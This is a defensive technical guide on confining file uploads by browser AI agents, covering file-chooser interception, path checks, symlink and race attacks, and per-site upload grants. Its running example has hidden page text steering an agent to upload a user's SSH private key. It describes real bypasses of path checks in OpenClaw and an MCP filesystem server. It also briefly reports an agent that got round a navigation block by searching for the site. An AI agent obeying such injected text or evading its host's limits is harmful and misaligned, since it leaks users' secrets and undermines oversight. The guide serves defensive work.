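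An agent can attach a file without triggering a file-selection event, so the event is not a safeguard. `DOM.setFileInputFiles` works on any file input that the host can identify, even if nobody has clicked it. `input.setFiles` doesn't need a click either, because a program can find the input by searching the page, according to MDN. Playwright's `browser_drop` tool takes a target on the page and a list of absolute paths, without using a picker.

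Suppose Ana's host checks file paths only in the code that responds to `Page.fileChooserOpened`. The hidden text at jobs.example could then prompt the agent to drop the private key onto the page. No file picker would open, so the check would never run and the page would get the key. The check therefore belongs in every function that accepts a path.

| Way in for a file | Picker event? | What the host should do |
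|---|---|---|
| Tool that answers an open picker | Yes | Test each path before supplying it |
| Command that sets files on an input directly | No | Test each path before sending the command |
| Drop tool with file paths | No | Test each path before the drop |
| Tool that runs automation code or forwards protocol messages | Not necessarily | Keep it from the model, or test the paths in every command it sends |
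| Another program connected to the browser | Not necessarily | Restrict who can connect |
| Native picker operated by mouse and keyboard | Only if enabled | Suppress the picker, since the host never receives a path |
| Command that installs a browser extension from a path | No | Keep it from the model |

Two of these are easy to overlook. One is a tool that runs automation code, which is convenient for unusual pages, but the code can call the file commands directly and skip the host's upload function. The other is a connection from another program. By default, Chromium (2018) lets a program that uses the protocol read local files, so if the agent can run commands on Ana's laptop and reach the browser's debugging connection, it could attach the key without going through the host.

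The table includes the extension command, BiDi's `webExtension.install`, because it can read a folder or archive from whatever path the caller gives. It loads those files into the browser rather than sending them to a website. An agent that fills in job applications doesn't need this command.

Besides `paths`, `browser_drop` has a `data` parameter for text that the model writes itself, and a path test can't check that text. If the agent had already read the private key with another tool, it could drop the key's contents onto the page as text. Preventing that requires limiting what the agent can read.

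### Pickers without a file input

A page can also open a picker without a file input by calling `showOpenFilePicker`. Automation tools used to miss these pickers. Lightrun has a copy of a Puppeteer bug report about an early version of the interface, in which the native dialog appeared but the program timed out after waiting 30 seconds for an event. According to a 2022 answer to the Stack Overflow question *playwright upload file on non input element*, `showOpenFilePicker` still produced no event in Playwright.

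Chromium's current definitions imply that the browser also reports pickers not opened by a file input, because the event includes `backendNodeId` only if a file input opened the picker. Interception should then suppress the native dialog for these pickers too. This is an inference, so a host's developers should test it with the browser version they ship.

Even when the host receives the event, it can only refuse the selection. It can't supply a file, because `DOM.setFileInputFiles` needs an input element. The sample code in web.dev's *How to open one or multiple files* ignores the "AbortError" that a page receives when the user cancels the picker. A real website may react differently, and one that receives no answer may hang.

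That sample also checks whether the browser supports the newer function before calling it. Websites that do this usually fall back to an ordinary file input. The DevTools Protocol lets a host run a script before the page's own scripts, so the host can trigger this fallback by removing `showOpenFilePicker`. This makes more websites work, but it should not replace the refusal. If a website offers no file input, Ana will have to attach her CV herself.

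BiDi is less settled on file pickers that have no input element. W3C's draft allows for them by making the event's `element` field optional. But the first step in its instructions for browsers uses the element to find the frame, and the draft includes no way to find the frame when there is no element.

### Whose disk a path names

The protocols send a file's path, not its contents, so the browser looks for the file on its own machine. The process that displays a web page in Chromium can't normally read the disk. In *Web Inspector*, Kania (2013) proposed `DOM.setFileInputFiles` for automation and noted that the browser would have to give that process access to the chosen files. The code for the command (Chromium, 2014) grants this access for every path on the list. It checks whether the controlling program has permission to use local files, but not where the files are, so it treats a private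 key the same way as a CV.

When the browser runs remotely, /home/ana/outbox/cv.pdf refers to a path on the provider's disk, where the file may be different or missing. Checking that path on Ana's laptop therefore doesn't show what the website will receive. The same problem can occur on a single computer if the browser runs in a container, because the container can have its own /home/ana/outbox.

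The simplest solution is to run the path test on the machine that runs the browser. If that machine is remote and Ana's CV exists only on her laptop, a program on the laptop has to test the path, read the approved file and copy it to the remote machine. The host then gives the browser the location of the copy. The agent must not be able to write to that location, or it could replace the copy before the browser reads it.

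Browser extensions can also use the DevTools Protocol, but `DOM.setFileInputFiles` fails with the message "Not allowed" when the client lacks permission to read local files. An extension most likely gets that permission from the "Allow access to file URLs" switch in Chrome's settings. Chromium's developers used the same setting to decide whether an extension may debug pages with file:// addresses.

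The switch gives an extension far more access than an upload needs. wOxxOm (2023), a contributor to Chromium's forum for extension developers, confirmed in *What does "Allow access to file URLs"* that an extension with this access could search a disk by guessing common paths and upload what it found. The access is read-only, so the extension couldn't change or delete files. If Ana turns the switch on to let an agent attach her CV, Chrome will also let the extension read her private key. Only the extension's own code would then limit uploads to the outbox.

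### Ana's upload as a message trace

The trace below shows the upload in Chrome, with identifiers shortened and routine replies left out. Ana's host has approved one directory, /home/ana/outbox.

```
host -> browser    Page.enable
host -> browser    Page.setInterceptFileChooserDialog
                     enabled: true
browser -> host    Page.frameNavigated
                     frame: F1, securityOrigin: https://jobs.example
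host -> browser    [mouse click on "Attach CV", requested by the model]
browser -> host    Page.fileChooserOpened
                     frameId: F1, mode: selectSingle, backendNodeId: 57
host               [reports the request to the model]
host               [receives the path /home/ana/outbox/cv.pdf]
host               [tests the path for https://jobs.example: approved]
host -> browser    DOM.setFileInputFiles
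                     files: [/home/ana/outbox/cv.pdf], backendNodeId: 57
browser -> host    success
```

A page can read a file as soon as it is selected, so the host has to decide whether to allow it before sending `DOM.setFileInputFiles`. Clearing the input afterwards, which both protocols allow, does not remove data the page has already read.

If the model has followed the hidden text, it supplies the path of the private key in /home/ana/.ssh. The steps are the same until the host checks the path, and this time the check fails. The host reports the refusal to the model and sends nothing to the browser, so the page never receives the key or its name.

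### A handler that refuses by default

The following pseudocode puts these steps into a handler. The placeholder `check_path` tests whether a path really leads into an approved directory and applies any rule about which websites may receive the file. It returns the path the browser should use, or fails.

```
pending = {}      # at most one open request per tab

when a tab or a separate frame target starts:
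    send Page.enable
    send Page.setInterceptFileChooserDialog(enabled = true)
    if either command fails: close the tab

when Page.fileChooserOpened arrives:
    if backendNodeId is missing:
        report "refused: the page did not use a file input"
    else:
        origin = origin_of(frameId)
        pending[tab] = (frameId, origin, backendNodeId, mode)
        report the frame's origin and "supply a path, or none to cancel"

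upload_tool(tab, paths):
    request = take pending[tab] and delete it
    if there is no request:  return "refused"
    if paths is empty:       return "cancelled"
    return attach(request, paths)

attach(request, paths):      # the only code that may send files to an input
    try:
        require that request.origin is known
        require one path, unless request.mode is selectMultiple
        approved = check_path(path, request.origin) for every path
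        require that origin_of(request.frameId) is still request.origin
    if anything fails:
        return "refused"

    send DOM.setFileInputFiles(approved, request.backendNodeId)
    if the browser confirms: return "attached"
    otherwise:               return "unknown"
```

The handler sends a file only after every test has passed. It refuses if the origin is missing, `check_path` crashes or the frame has moved to another website. If the model supplies two paths and one fails, the browser receives neither file, which avoids a half-completed form and makes the result easier to explain to Ana.

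The browser must receive the path that `check_path` returns, not the text the model wrote. Otherwise, the browser could open a different file from the one the host checked.

The handler records the origin when the picker opens and compares it with the frame's current origin just before it sends the file, because the frame can load another page during the several seconds a model may take to answer. The browser would probably reject an element that no longer exists, but the comparison adds little work. If the connection breaks after the host has sent the command, the result is "unknown". The page may already have the file, so the host should treat it as sent and not report a refusal.

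A tool that sets files without a picker should build the same kind of request from the input it has found, then call `attach`. A tool that drops files needs the same checks but ends with a different command. To test these controls, a developer can put a harmless text file outside the outbox and try to attach it through a picker, directly to an input, and by dropping it. The attempts should include a new tab and an embedded frame from another website, and the test page should record any file it receives. If the page receives the text file, some function is still sending paths without calling `check_path`.

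## How does a host confine uploads to approved directories?

A host confines uploads by resolving each path to the actual file and refusing the file unless it is inside an approved directory. In the handler above, `check_path` does this. OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, had no such check until February 2026. Before then, its browser tool passed any upload path to Playwright, which attached the file to the page.

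### OpenClaw's upload flaw

The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2026-26329. OSV's *GHSA-cv7m-c9jx-vg7q* (2026), an advisory in a database of flaws in open-source software, lists what an attacker needed:

- a connection to the Gateway, the OpenClaw server that receives requests, or to the equivalent browser-control functions
- a valid token or password for the Gateway
- a session in which OpenClaw's settings permitted the browser tool.

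In common default set-ups, the Gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, and even those require a token. According to OSV, this was therefore not a "drive-by" issue, though the risk was greater for owners who had opened the Gateway to a local network or a tunnel.

An attacker who met these conditions could read arbitrary files on the Gateway's machine. Playwright put the chosen file into a file input, where the page's scripts could read it. A snapshot of the page could also return the contents to the attacker. The advisory scores the flaw at 7.1 out of 10, "high", on version 4 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). GitLab's *CVE-2026-26329* (2026) gives 6.5, "medium", on version 3.1. Both scores are based on an attacker who needs low privileges and no help from the user, and who can read data but not change it. NVD's *CVE-2026-26329 Detail*, the US government's record,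 repeats the 7.1 and adds no score of its own.

The preconditions describe someone who sends requests to the Gateway directly. Hidden text on a page can instead mislead a model into calling the upload tool from a session that already has permission. An owner who kept the Gateway private may therefore still have been exposed to prompt injection, although OSV does not cover that case.

OpenClaw version 2026.2.14 confines uploads to one temporary directory, so users now have to put a file there before the agent can attach it. The commit that made the change, *fix(security): harden archive extraction (#16203)*, also updated the documentation's example path from /tmp/file.pdf to /tmp/openclaw/uploads/file.pdf.

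The fix was incomplete because it examined only the text of a path. A symbolic link, a directory entry that redirects to another path, could sit inside the uploads directory and point outside it. In *fix(browser): block upload symlink escapes (#21972)*, mbelinky closed that gap by making the check open the file and determine its actual location. OpenClaw's check later needed at least two more corrections.

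### The path check

A check that avoids these mistakes has seven steps.

1. Refuse an empty path or one that contains a null character. On Windows, also refuse network paths.
2. If the path is relative, put the approved directory in front of it. Leave any ".." segments, which mean "go up one folder", where they are.
3. Ask the operating system for the canonical path, the file's absolute location after the system has followed every ".." segment and symbolic link.
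4. Get the canonical path of the approved directory in the same way.
5. Split both paths into components at the slashes and compare them in order. The file's path must begin with all of the directory's components and have at least one more.
6. Require a regular file, and refuse folders, devices and named pipes (channels between programs that look like files).
7. Refuse the upload if any step raises an error, including when the file does not exist.

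The host should not remove ".." from the path's text in step 2, because doing so can change which file the path refers to. Suppose Ana's outbox contains a symbolic link called "old" that leads to /home/ana/archive/2025, and the model asks for /home/ana/outbox/old/../notes.txt. A program that removes ".." from the text gets /home/ana/outbox/notes.txt, which is inside the outbox. But the operating system follows the link before it goes up a folder, so it opens /home/ana/archive/notes.txt.

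The host has to resolve links in both the file's path and the approved directory's path, because the directory may itself lie behind a link. On a Mac, for example, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp. If the host resolves only the file's path, the two never match and it refuses every upload. A later OpenClaw commit, *Browser*, made the upload check accept canonical paths when the uploads directory was a link.

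If a host resolves an approved directory that is a link, whoever controls the link controls which files count as approved. According to Miggo's *GHSA-xmv6-r34m-62p4*, OpenClaw fell back to a folder in the system's temporary directory when its usual one was unavailable, without checking whether that folder was a link. An attacker with access to the machine could create the folder in advance as a link to "/", the top of the disk, and every file would then count as inside it. Ana's host should resolve /home/ana/outbox once, when she approves it, and stop uploads if the path later leads somewhere else.

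Some upload forms accept a whole folder. Step 6 rejects folders, so to support these forms, a host has to list the folder's contents and run the check on every file, because a link can be several levels down.

### Five paths through three checks

The table shows how three checks treat requests from Ana's agent when the only approved directory is /home/ana/outbox. The prefix test checks whether the text begins with "/home/ana/outbox". The text check removes ".." from the text and then compares components. The canonical check follows the steps above. Ana's private key is in /home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519.

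| Requested path | Prefix test | Text check | Canonical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/outbox/cv.pdf | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| /home/ana/outbox/../.ssh/id_ed25519 | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| /home/ana/outbox-old/cv.pdf | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| /home/ana/outbox/letter.pdf, a symbolic link to the key | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| /home/ana/outbox/photo.jpg, a hard link to the key | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

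The prefix test wrongly accepts "outbox-old" when the approved directory is "outbox", because it compares characters and the first 16 characters of both paths are the same. Comparing whole path components fixes this, since "outbox-old" and "outbox" are different components. Adding a slash to the end of the approved path before comparing also works.

Only the canonical check catches the symbolic link, because the text /home/ana/outbox/letter.pdf doesn't show that the link leads to the key. Programmers often check the text and then open the file with a function that follows links. GitLab's *GHSA-5ghc-98wh-gwwf* (2026) records that OpenClaw's developers did this again in the code that serves files for OpenClaw's control page.

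A hard link gets past all three checks. It gives a file's contents another name, and neither name redirects to the other. If photo.jpg is a hard link to the private key, its canonical path is therefore still /home/ana/outbox/photo.jpg. However, the file system counts each file's names. The private key normally has a count of one, and the link raises it to two, so a host can refuse any file with a count above one. This will occasionally block a harmless document, since some backup programs use hard links to save space, but Ana can make an ordinary copy and attach that.

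Ana might have put a link in the outbox for convenience, or an agent that can run commands might create one there while following instructions on a hostile page. Archives can also contain links. The OpenClaw commit that first confined uploads also added a test that the program refuses to unpack an archive containing a symbolic link.

Developers can turn these five rows into automated tests. mbelinky's commit has tests for a valid file, a ".." path, a missing file and a symbolic link. The symbolic-link test does not run on Windows, although Windows also supports symbolic links.

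### Letter case and Windows network paths

Linux treats "outbox" and "Outbox" as two different folders, while macOS and Windows usually treat them as one. If a host converts paths to lower case before comparing them, it will allow uploads from /home/ana/Outbox on Linux even if Ana approved only /home/ana/outbox. An exact comparison can wrongly refuse cv.pdf on a Mac because the model capitalized a letter in the path, but this does little harm because the model can try again.

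With a list of forbidden folders, the same mismatch would leak the key, because a request for ".SSH" would not match the forbidden name ".ssh", but a Mac would open the same folder. A host can avoid comparing names by using the numbers that the file system assigns to folders. It checks each parent folder in turn, starting from the file, and allows the upload if a folder's device and file numbers match those of the approved directory. If it reaches the top of the disk without a match, it refuses.

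Windows also has network paths, called UNC paths, which begin with two backslashes and a server name, as in `\\server\share\cv.pdf`. When the host resolves one, Windows contacts that server and may try to log in with Ana's account. An attacker who gets the agent to request a file from his own server may therefore receive that login attempt even if the host then refuses the upload. The host has to reject such a path from its text alone, before passing it to the operating system.

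Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* describes similar rules for a version of the Claude Desktop application. Administrators can list the locations from which users may attach folders. The application resolves paths before comparing them with this list, so links and ".." can't lead outside the approved locations. It does not support raw network paths. A user can assign a drive letter to a network folder and attach it through the folder picker, but the agent can't attach one itself, a restriction that Anthropic calls a security boundary. On macOS, the application currently treats network folders under /Volumes as local folders.

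OpenClaw's web chat could also embed files from local and network-style paths without applying the directory check, according to GitLab's *GHSA-mr34-9552-qr95* (2026). Its code for Feishu, a workplace messaging service, read files for image uploads in its own way. GitLab's *GHSA-qp56-gp47-jwj3* (2026), since withdrawn as a duplicate of another advisory, reports that this code could read files outside the permitted area up to version 2026.3.24, weeks after the browser fix.

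### Two flaws in the MCP filesystem server

The best-documented failures of prefix and link checks come from the Filesystem MCP Server, which Anthropic published as a reference implementation. The server lets a model read and write files in directories that the user lists when starting it. It needs the same kind of path check as a host that confines uploads, although it does not upload anything to websites. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, describes two ways to bypass that check.

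In CVE-2025-53110, the server normalized the requested path, then used `startsWith` to check whether it began with the path of an approved directory. Approving /private/tmp/allow_dir therefore also gave access to a neighbouring folder, /private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials, because its path begins with the same characters. Beber rates the severity at 7.3.

CVE-2025-53109 concerns symbolic links, which the server did check. It resolved the link, found that the target was outside the approved directories, and raised an "Access denied" error. But the handler that caught this error was written for files the server was about to create, which don't have a canonical path yet. It treated any error as a sign of a new file and checked only whether the folder containing the link was approved. In Beber's demonstration the folder was approved, so the server opened the link and reached /etc/sudoers,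 the file that determines who may act as administrator.

Beber combined the two flaws by using the prefix error to create a neighbouring folder and putting the link there. He could then read and write files anywhere the server's account could. By writing a file that macOS runs at login, he also got the computer to execute a program of his choice. During testing, the Claude model's output flagged the folder as missing from its list of approved directories and as a possible security vulnerability, but only after the model had opened the folder.

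OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) also lists a score of 7.3 for the link flaw. It lists 0.6.4 as the safe older version, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists 0.6.3. Both list 2025.7.1 as safe, and Beber recommends that version. Anthropic released it on 1 July 2025, about three months after he reported the flaws.

An upload check can reject any path where no file exists, because there is nothing to upload. When OpenClaw's developers added the link check, they kept an exception for missing files to preserve earlier behaviour. mbelinky's version refused links that led outside the approved directories, but if it found no file, it approved the path based on its text alone. Another program could then create such a link at that path before the browser opened it.

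### The race between check and use

An existing file can also change after the check. The browser receives a path and may not read the file until a script asks for its contents or the agent submits the form, perhaps minutes later. If another program replaces cv.pdf with a link to the private key during that time, the browser sends the key even though the host checked the CV. Using the canonical path does not prevent this, because the program can replace the file at that path.

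A host that checks a file's path before reading the file can be exposed to a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which the path's target changes after the check. GitLab's *GHSA-7xmq-g46g-f8pv* (2026) records one in OpenClaw, which validated the paths of media files and then read the files in a separate step. If someone changed where a link pointed between the two steps, OpenClaw could read a file outside its permitted area.

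A web page cannot exploit this race alone because it cannot change files on Ana's disk. An agent that can run commands or write files could change them, and an attacker could use hidden text to try to make it both replace the file and upload it. If the agent has no such tools and no hostile program runs under Ana's account, the main risk is uploading the wrong version by accident. For example, a synchronisation program might replace cv.pdf with a newer version after the host checks it, and Ana would then send a different CV from the one checked.

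OpenClaw's upload tool left a long gap between checking file paths and using them. The agent could supply paths before the page opened a file picker, and the program then waited up to 120 seconds for the picker to appear. OpenClaw's *fix(browser): revalidate upload paths at use time* added another check just before Playwright receives the paths, and this one refuses missing files. If the check fails while a picker is open, the program presses Escape. A much shorter gap remains because the check opens the file, notes its location and closes it, then passes on a path that the browser has to open itself.

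Chrome detects some changes made to a file after it is selected. In Mozilla's *Bug 1752057*, a developer notes that Chrome's and Safari's engines both raise an error when a page reads a selected file that has since changed. According to a related Mozilla discussion, no binding rule in the specification clearly requires this. Chromium has a similar error for uploads, *net::ERR_UPLOAD_FILE_CHANGED*, which users reported in a 2014 Chromium bug thread.

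This protection starts when the browser selects the file. If a program swaps cv.pdf for the key after the host's check but before the selection, Chrome treats the key as the original file and detects no change. The browser probably detects later changes by comparing modification times, and a program running under Ana's account can set those to any value. A host should therefore treat the error as a useful warning but not rely on it to prevent swaps.

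Chromium's own permission checks for uploads also depend on paths. When a page's process tries to upload a file, the browser checks whether that process may read the file's path. *Validate file uploads using unguessable tokens* (Jaju, 2026) proposed giving each upload a secret token that the browser would verify. These tokens resemble the capabilities that Hardy preferred, but in the version that reviewers discussed in late May, each token stood for a path, so it would not reveal that someone had replaced the file there.

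### Opening the file once

The host can close the gap by opening the file once and using that open file for every later step. When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a handle, which refers to the file itself, not its name. If another program then deletes cv.pdf or puts a link in its place, the handle still leads to the file the host opened. The host uses the handle to check the file's type and link count, then to copy its contents to a staging copy in a folder that the agent cannot change. The browser receives the path of the copy.

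If the host resolves the path and opens the file in separate operations, a race remains because the file can change in between. The manual page *openat2(2)* describes a Linux system call that combines the two. It opens a path relative to a directory the program already has open, and enforces restrictions as it follows each component of the path.

| Restriction | What Linux refuses | Error |
|---|---|---|
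| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Any step that leaves the directory, including by ".." or an absolute path | `EXDEV` |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | A symbolic link anywhere in the path | `ELOOP` |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | Special links, mostly in /proc, that lead for example to another process's open files | `ELOOP` |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | A step into another mounted file system | `EXDEV` |

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` alone would allow a relative link from one file in the outbox to another. Refusing all symbolic links is easier to reason about. The manual warns that refusing them indiscriminately can break working programs, because links are common, but it makes an exception for security purposes. If another program moves folders while Linux is following a ".." segment, the call may return `EAGAIN` because Linux could not rule out an escape. The host can retry a few times and then refuse the upload.

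None of the four restrictions detects a hard link, so the host still needs the link count.

Linux has had `openat2` since version 5.6, and FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent for its `RESOLVE_BENEATH` flag. FreeBSD's earlier version had a bug that made it effectively insecure. On Windows and macOS, a host can open the file first, ask the system for the open file's path, and check that the path is inside the approved directory.

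For Ana's laptop, assuming it runs Linux, `check_path` then looks like this:

```
when the host starts:
    root = open the directory /home/ana/outbox, and keep it open

check_path(text, origin):
    require that the site rules allow an upload to origin
    require that text begins with "/home/ana/outbox/"
    name = the rest of text

    file = openat2(root, name, read-only and non-blocking,
                   RESOLVE_BENEATH + RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS +
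                   RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS + RESOLVE_NO_XDEV)
    require that file is a regular file
    require that file has a link count of 1

    folder = a new folder with a random name in the staging area
    copy = folder + "/" + the last component of name
    write the contents of file to copy, stopping at the size limit
    close file
    return the path of copy

    if anything fails: delete any partial copy and refuse
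```

The second line of `check_path` tests the path's prefix. The prefix ends in a slash, so outbox-old doesn't match, and Linux enforces the boundary for the rest of the path. If the model adds an extra slash to get an absolute path past this test, as in `/home/ana/outbox//home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the text after the prefix begins with a slash and `RESOLVE_BENEATH` rejects it. Opening the file in non-blocking mode keeps the host from freezing while it waits for data from a named pipe.

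When the agent asks to upload cv.pdf, the host copies the file into a randomly named folder and sends the copy's path to the browser in `DOM.setFileInputFiles`. The copy keeps the original filename because the website sees it, and the random folder keeps files with the same name separate. If a program later replaces the original, jobs.example still gets the version the host opened. The host can also hash the copy and know that the hash matches the file the browser received.

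Ordinary file permissions may not protect the staging area. If the host, the browser and the agent's command tool all run under Ana's account, any of them can change the copy. Marking it read-only doesn't prevent this, because a file's owner can remove the mark. The host can keep the copies under a separate account and let the browser read them, or run the agent's command tool in a sandbox that cannot write to the staging area.

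The outbox needs the same protection, because if the agent saved a copy of the private key there as an ordinary file, `check_path` would approve it.

The host should keep each copy until the tab closes or moves to another page. Deleting it right after selection would make some uploads fail, because the page or the browser may not have read it yet. The host should also empty the staging area on startup, since a crash could otherwise leave Ana's CV there indefinitely.

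## Which files may go to which sites, and who decides?

The path check keeps Ana's private key on her laptop, but it doesn't stop the agent from attaching her CV to a form on the wrong website. So a host needs a rule about destinations as well as folders, and someone has to decide who may change that rule. Products usually leave the choice of files to a developer, an administrator or the user. None of the four file settings compared below ties a particular file to a particular website.

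### How four products grant access to files

Playwright's MCP server has limited uploads to its workspace roots since version 0.0.55, released in early 2026. The limit covers file pickers, the command that sets files directly and the server's own file tools, according to NewReleases' copy of the release notes, *npm @playwright/mcp 0.0.55*. If no roots are configured, the server uses its current working directory, usually the folder it was started from.

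The option `--allow-unrestricted-file-access` turns the limit off. It also lets the browser open file:// addresses, so a person who only wants to upload a document from another folder gives the agent a way to read local files in the browser. According to Playwright's *Configuration*, this option can be set in a configuration file, in an environment variable or on the command line, so anyone checking whether the limit is on has to look in all three places.

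Playwright's developers describe the limit, along with the server's lists of allowed and blocked websites, as "convenience defenses to catch unintended access, not a security boundary". They warn that someone can deliberately work around these defences, and recommend relying on permissions in the client, the program that connects the model to the server. Persuading the model doesn't switch the limit off, but the developers don't promise that it covers every route to a file, so Ana should also run the server in a sandbox without access to .ssh.

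Amazon's Nova Act, a toolkit for building browser agents, has a stricter default. AWS's *Nova Act SDK security* describes a list of path patterns, `allowed_file_upload_paths`, which starts empty, so uploads are off until a developer adds a pattern. A pattern can name one file, everything in a directory or, with a single asterisk, every file on the machine. A separate list controls which local files the browser may open, so a developer can allow uploads without allowing file:// browsing.

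Nova Act developers can also supply a function that receives the current page's address after each observation and can stop the agent. This function can keep the agent on approved websites, but it isn't connected to the upload list. So if a developer approves two documents and two websites, the agent can upload either document to either website.

In the version of Claude Desktop whose path rules appeared in the previous section, an administrator lists the allowed folders in `allowedWorkspaceFolders`, and the user attaches folders within those limits to a session. If the administrator leaves the setting out, users can attach any folder they can open, but an empty list lets them attach none. Anthropic warns that the agent can read and change everything in an attached folder and advises administrators to keep sensitive data elsewhere. This permission covers work on local files and includes no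 rule about websites.

Browser Use, another toolkit for browser agents, grants the narrowest access. In a published copy of its upload example, the developer supplies a list of file paths, and the upload function refuses any path that doesn't exactly match one on the list. The agent can't upload a new file from the same folder until someone adds its path. The function compares only the text of the paths, so it would still accept a listed path if another program had replaced the file there with a symbolic link to another file.

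| Setting | Who grants | What | If nobody sets it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playwright MCP's workspace roots | Whoever configures the client or starts the server | Folders | Current working directory | While the server runs with those roots |
| Nova Act's upload paths | Developer | Files, folders or everything | No uploads | For the agent object that the developer creates |
| Claude Desktop's folder list | Administrator, then user | Folders to read and change | Any folder the user can open | List: until the administrator changes it; attached folder: the session |
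| Browser Use's example | Developer | Named files | No uploads if the list is empty | While the agent runs with that list |

Users can easily miss how long an agent keeps access to a file. In Browser Use's cloud service, which runs the browser on the company's machines, files attached to a session stay available for follow-up requests in that session. Suppose Ana attaches her CV for a job application and then, in the same session, asks the agent to compare flats for rent. The agent still has access to the CV, although the new task doesn't need it.

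### The end of MCP roots

Playwright's term "workspace roots" comes from a feature of MCP. A client can give a server a list of folders, called roots, that are relevant to the user's work. The Model Context Protocol specification calls roots "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". A server should respect them, but the protocol doesn't enforce this. If Ana's client lists only her outbox, a badly written server can still open her private key.

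The protocol's maintainers deprecated roots in the version dated 28 July 2026, and they advise against using the feature in new software. It will stay in the specification for at least twelve months after that version's release, so existing set-ups need not break before the summer of 2027. According to Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots*, from the documentation for one of the official toolkits, nothing replaces roots, and developers should instead pass paths through tool arguments, resource addresses or the host's configuration.

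For upload control, the configuration is the only suitable place to set the approved directory, because the model writes the tool arguments. If the directory were an argument, an agent misled by hidden text could supply /home/ana/.ssh as the directory and the SSH key as the file.

The change may also affect people who use Playwright's server without altering any settings. If a new version of Ana's client stops sending roots, and the server still behaves as its release notes describe, the server will use its working directory as the approved area. If the client starts the server in /home/ana, that area will include .ssh. Ana can avoid this by having the client start the server in /home/ana/outbox. She can then test that the server refuses a harmless file stored elsewhere in her home folder.

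### Why a list of folders is not enough

Suppose Ana also puts a passport scan in her outbox because a letting agency asked for it. The path check now approves the scan for every website, so if a page at jobs.example asks for proof of identity, the agent can attach the scan there. As Ana uses the outbox for more tasks, the folder's name becomes a weaker guide to where each file should go.

A flaw in OpenClaw shows the risk of checking a file's folder but not its destination. GitLab's *GHSA-jjgj-cpp9-cvpv* (2026) explains that OpenClaw looked for file paths in the text that MCP tools returned, and sent those files to outside messaging services such as Discord and Slack. A malicious tool server could add a path to its reply and have OpenClaw send the file. OpenClaw did compare the path with a list of approved folders, but by default that list included the system's temporary directory, where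 many programs leave files.

That directory is /tmp on Linux. In its February fix for browser uploads, OpenClaw had told users to put files in a folder inside it, /tmp/openclaw/uploads. A hostile tool server may therefore also have had access to a document placed there for one website, even though both checks accepted only approved folders.

### A rule with five parts

A more complete rule describes one permitted transfer. It has five parts, and the host allows an upload only if all of them match.

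- Files: the exact documents, not the folder they are in.
- Receiving origin: the origin of the frame that will get the file.
- Task: the user's request for which she gave the permission.
- Expiry: the time after which the permission ends even if the task is still open.
- Number of uploads: how many times the host may send a file under this permission.

For Ana's application, the host could store this grant:

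```
files:     cv.pdf, identified by a hash of its contents
origin:    https://jobs.example
task:      the request Ana typed at 14:02
expires:   15:02
uploads:   1
```

The hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents. If the agent or a synchronisation program replaces cv.pdf after Ana approves it, the new file has a different hash and the host refuses it. Checking the hash also solves the problem of the two CVs in her outbox, provided that Ana approved the right one.

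The host can track tasks by numbering Ana's requests and closing each one when the agent finishes or she asks for something else. Only a message from Ana can open a task. The host can't determine whether an upload serves her purpose, but it can stop a permission for the job application from carrying over to her search for a flat. The expiry time covers tasks that never close, for example because the agent stopped halfway and Ana forgot about it.

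Limiting how many times the same file can go to the same site does little for secrecy. If jobs.example already has Ana's CV, sending the same file again reveals nothing new. A limit of one upload does prevent a duplicate application, and it reduces the damage when a grant covers several documents. Websites sometimes reject a file and ask for it again, so a limit of two may save Ana an interruption.

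The host applies the rule to the staging copy, just before it sends the file to the browser:

```
use_grant(copy, origin, task):
    in one locked step:
        find a grant where
            the hash of copy is in grant.files
            origin is exactly grant.origin
            task is grant.task, and is still open
            the current time is before grant.expires
            grant.uploads is above 0
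        if there is none: refuse
        subtract 1 from grant.uploads
    allow
```

The lock prevents two tabs from both using the last permitted upload. The host subtracts the upload from the number remaining before it sends the file, and doesn't add it back if the handler's result is "unknown".

With this grant in place, the host would treat the agent's requests as follows.

| What the agent tries to attach | Where | Result | Part that fails |
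|---|---|---|---|
| cv.pdf | https://jobs.example | Allowed | None |
| The private key | https://jobs.example | Refused | Files |
| The passport scan from the outbox | https://jobs.example | Refused | Files |
| cv.pdf | http://jobs.example, without encryption | Refused | Receiving origin |
| cv.pdf | A frame from https://ads.example on the jobs.example page | Refused | Receiving origin |
| cv.pdf, while Ana is looking for a flat | https://jobs.example | Refused | Task |
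| cv.pdf, a second time | https://jobs.example | Refused | Number of uploads |

The embedded frame can be legitimate. Many employers use an outside company to collect applications, so the upload button on the jobs.example page might belong to https://forms.example. The whole page looks like jobs.example to Ana, but the host refuses the frame's file request because it comes from a different origin, just as it would refuse a request from the advertiser's frame.

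The host shouldn't accept a frame just because the page around it is approved, since every advertiser with a frame on the page could then request Ana's CV. It should tell Ana that forms.example is requesting the file and let her create a second grant if she recognises the company. The agent can pass on the request but can't approve it.

A hostile website might also be able to embed a genuine jobs.example form in a frame on its own page, surrounded by misleading text. The receiving origin would still match the grant. To prevent this, the host can also check the address of the outermost page and refuse the upload if it isn't one Ana expected.

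Origins must match exactly. A rule that accepts any address beginning with "https://jobs.example" would also accept https://jobs.example.attacker.example, which belongs to someone else. A pattern that accepts every subdomain of jobs.example is safer, but it could accept pages that the site's customers control.

Even a rule that allows uploads to only one exact origin can be too broad. On a file-sharing service, Ana's private folder and a stranger's public folder may have the same origin, so a rule based only on the website would treat them the same. The host then also needs information about what the agent is doing on the website.

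### Rules chosen for each task

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that distinguishes between actions on the same website by examining the requests that a browser sends to web servers. A click at the same point on the screen might open an email or delete it, depending on the page, but the resulting request usually shows which.

The researchers also found that limits on an agent's tools were easy to get around. When they blocked an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. A limit on requests applies no matter how the agent reaches the page.

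CELLMATE works in five steps.

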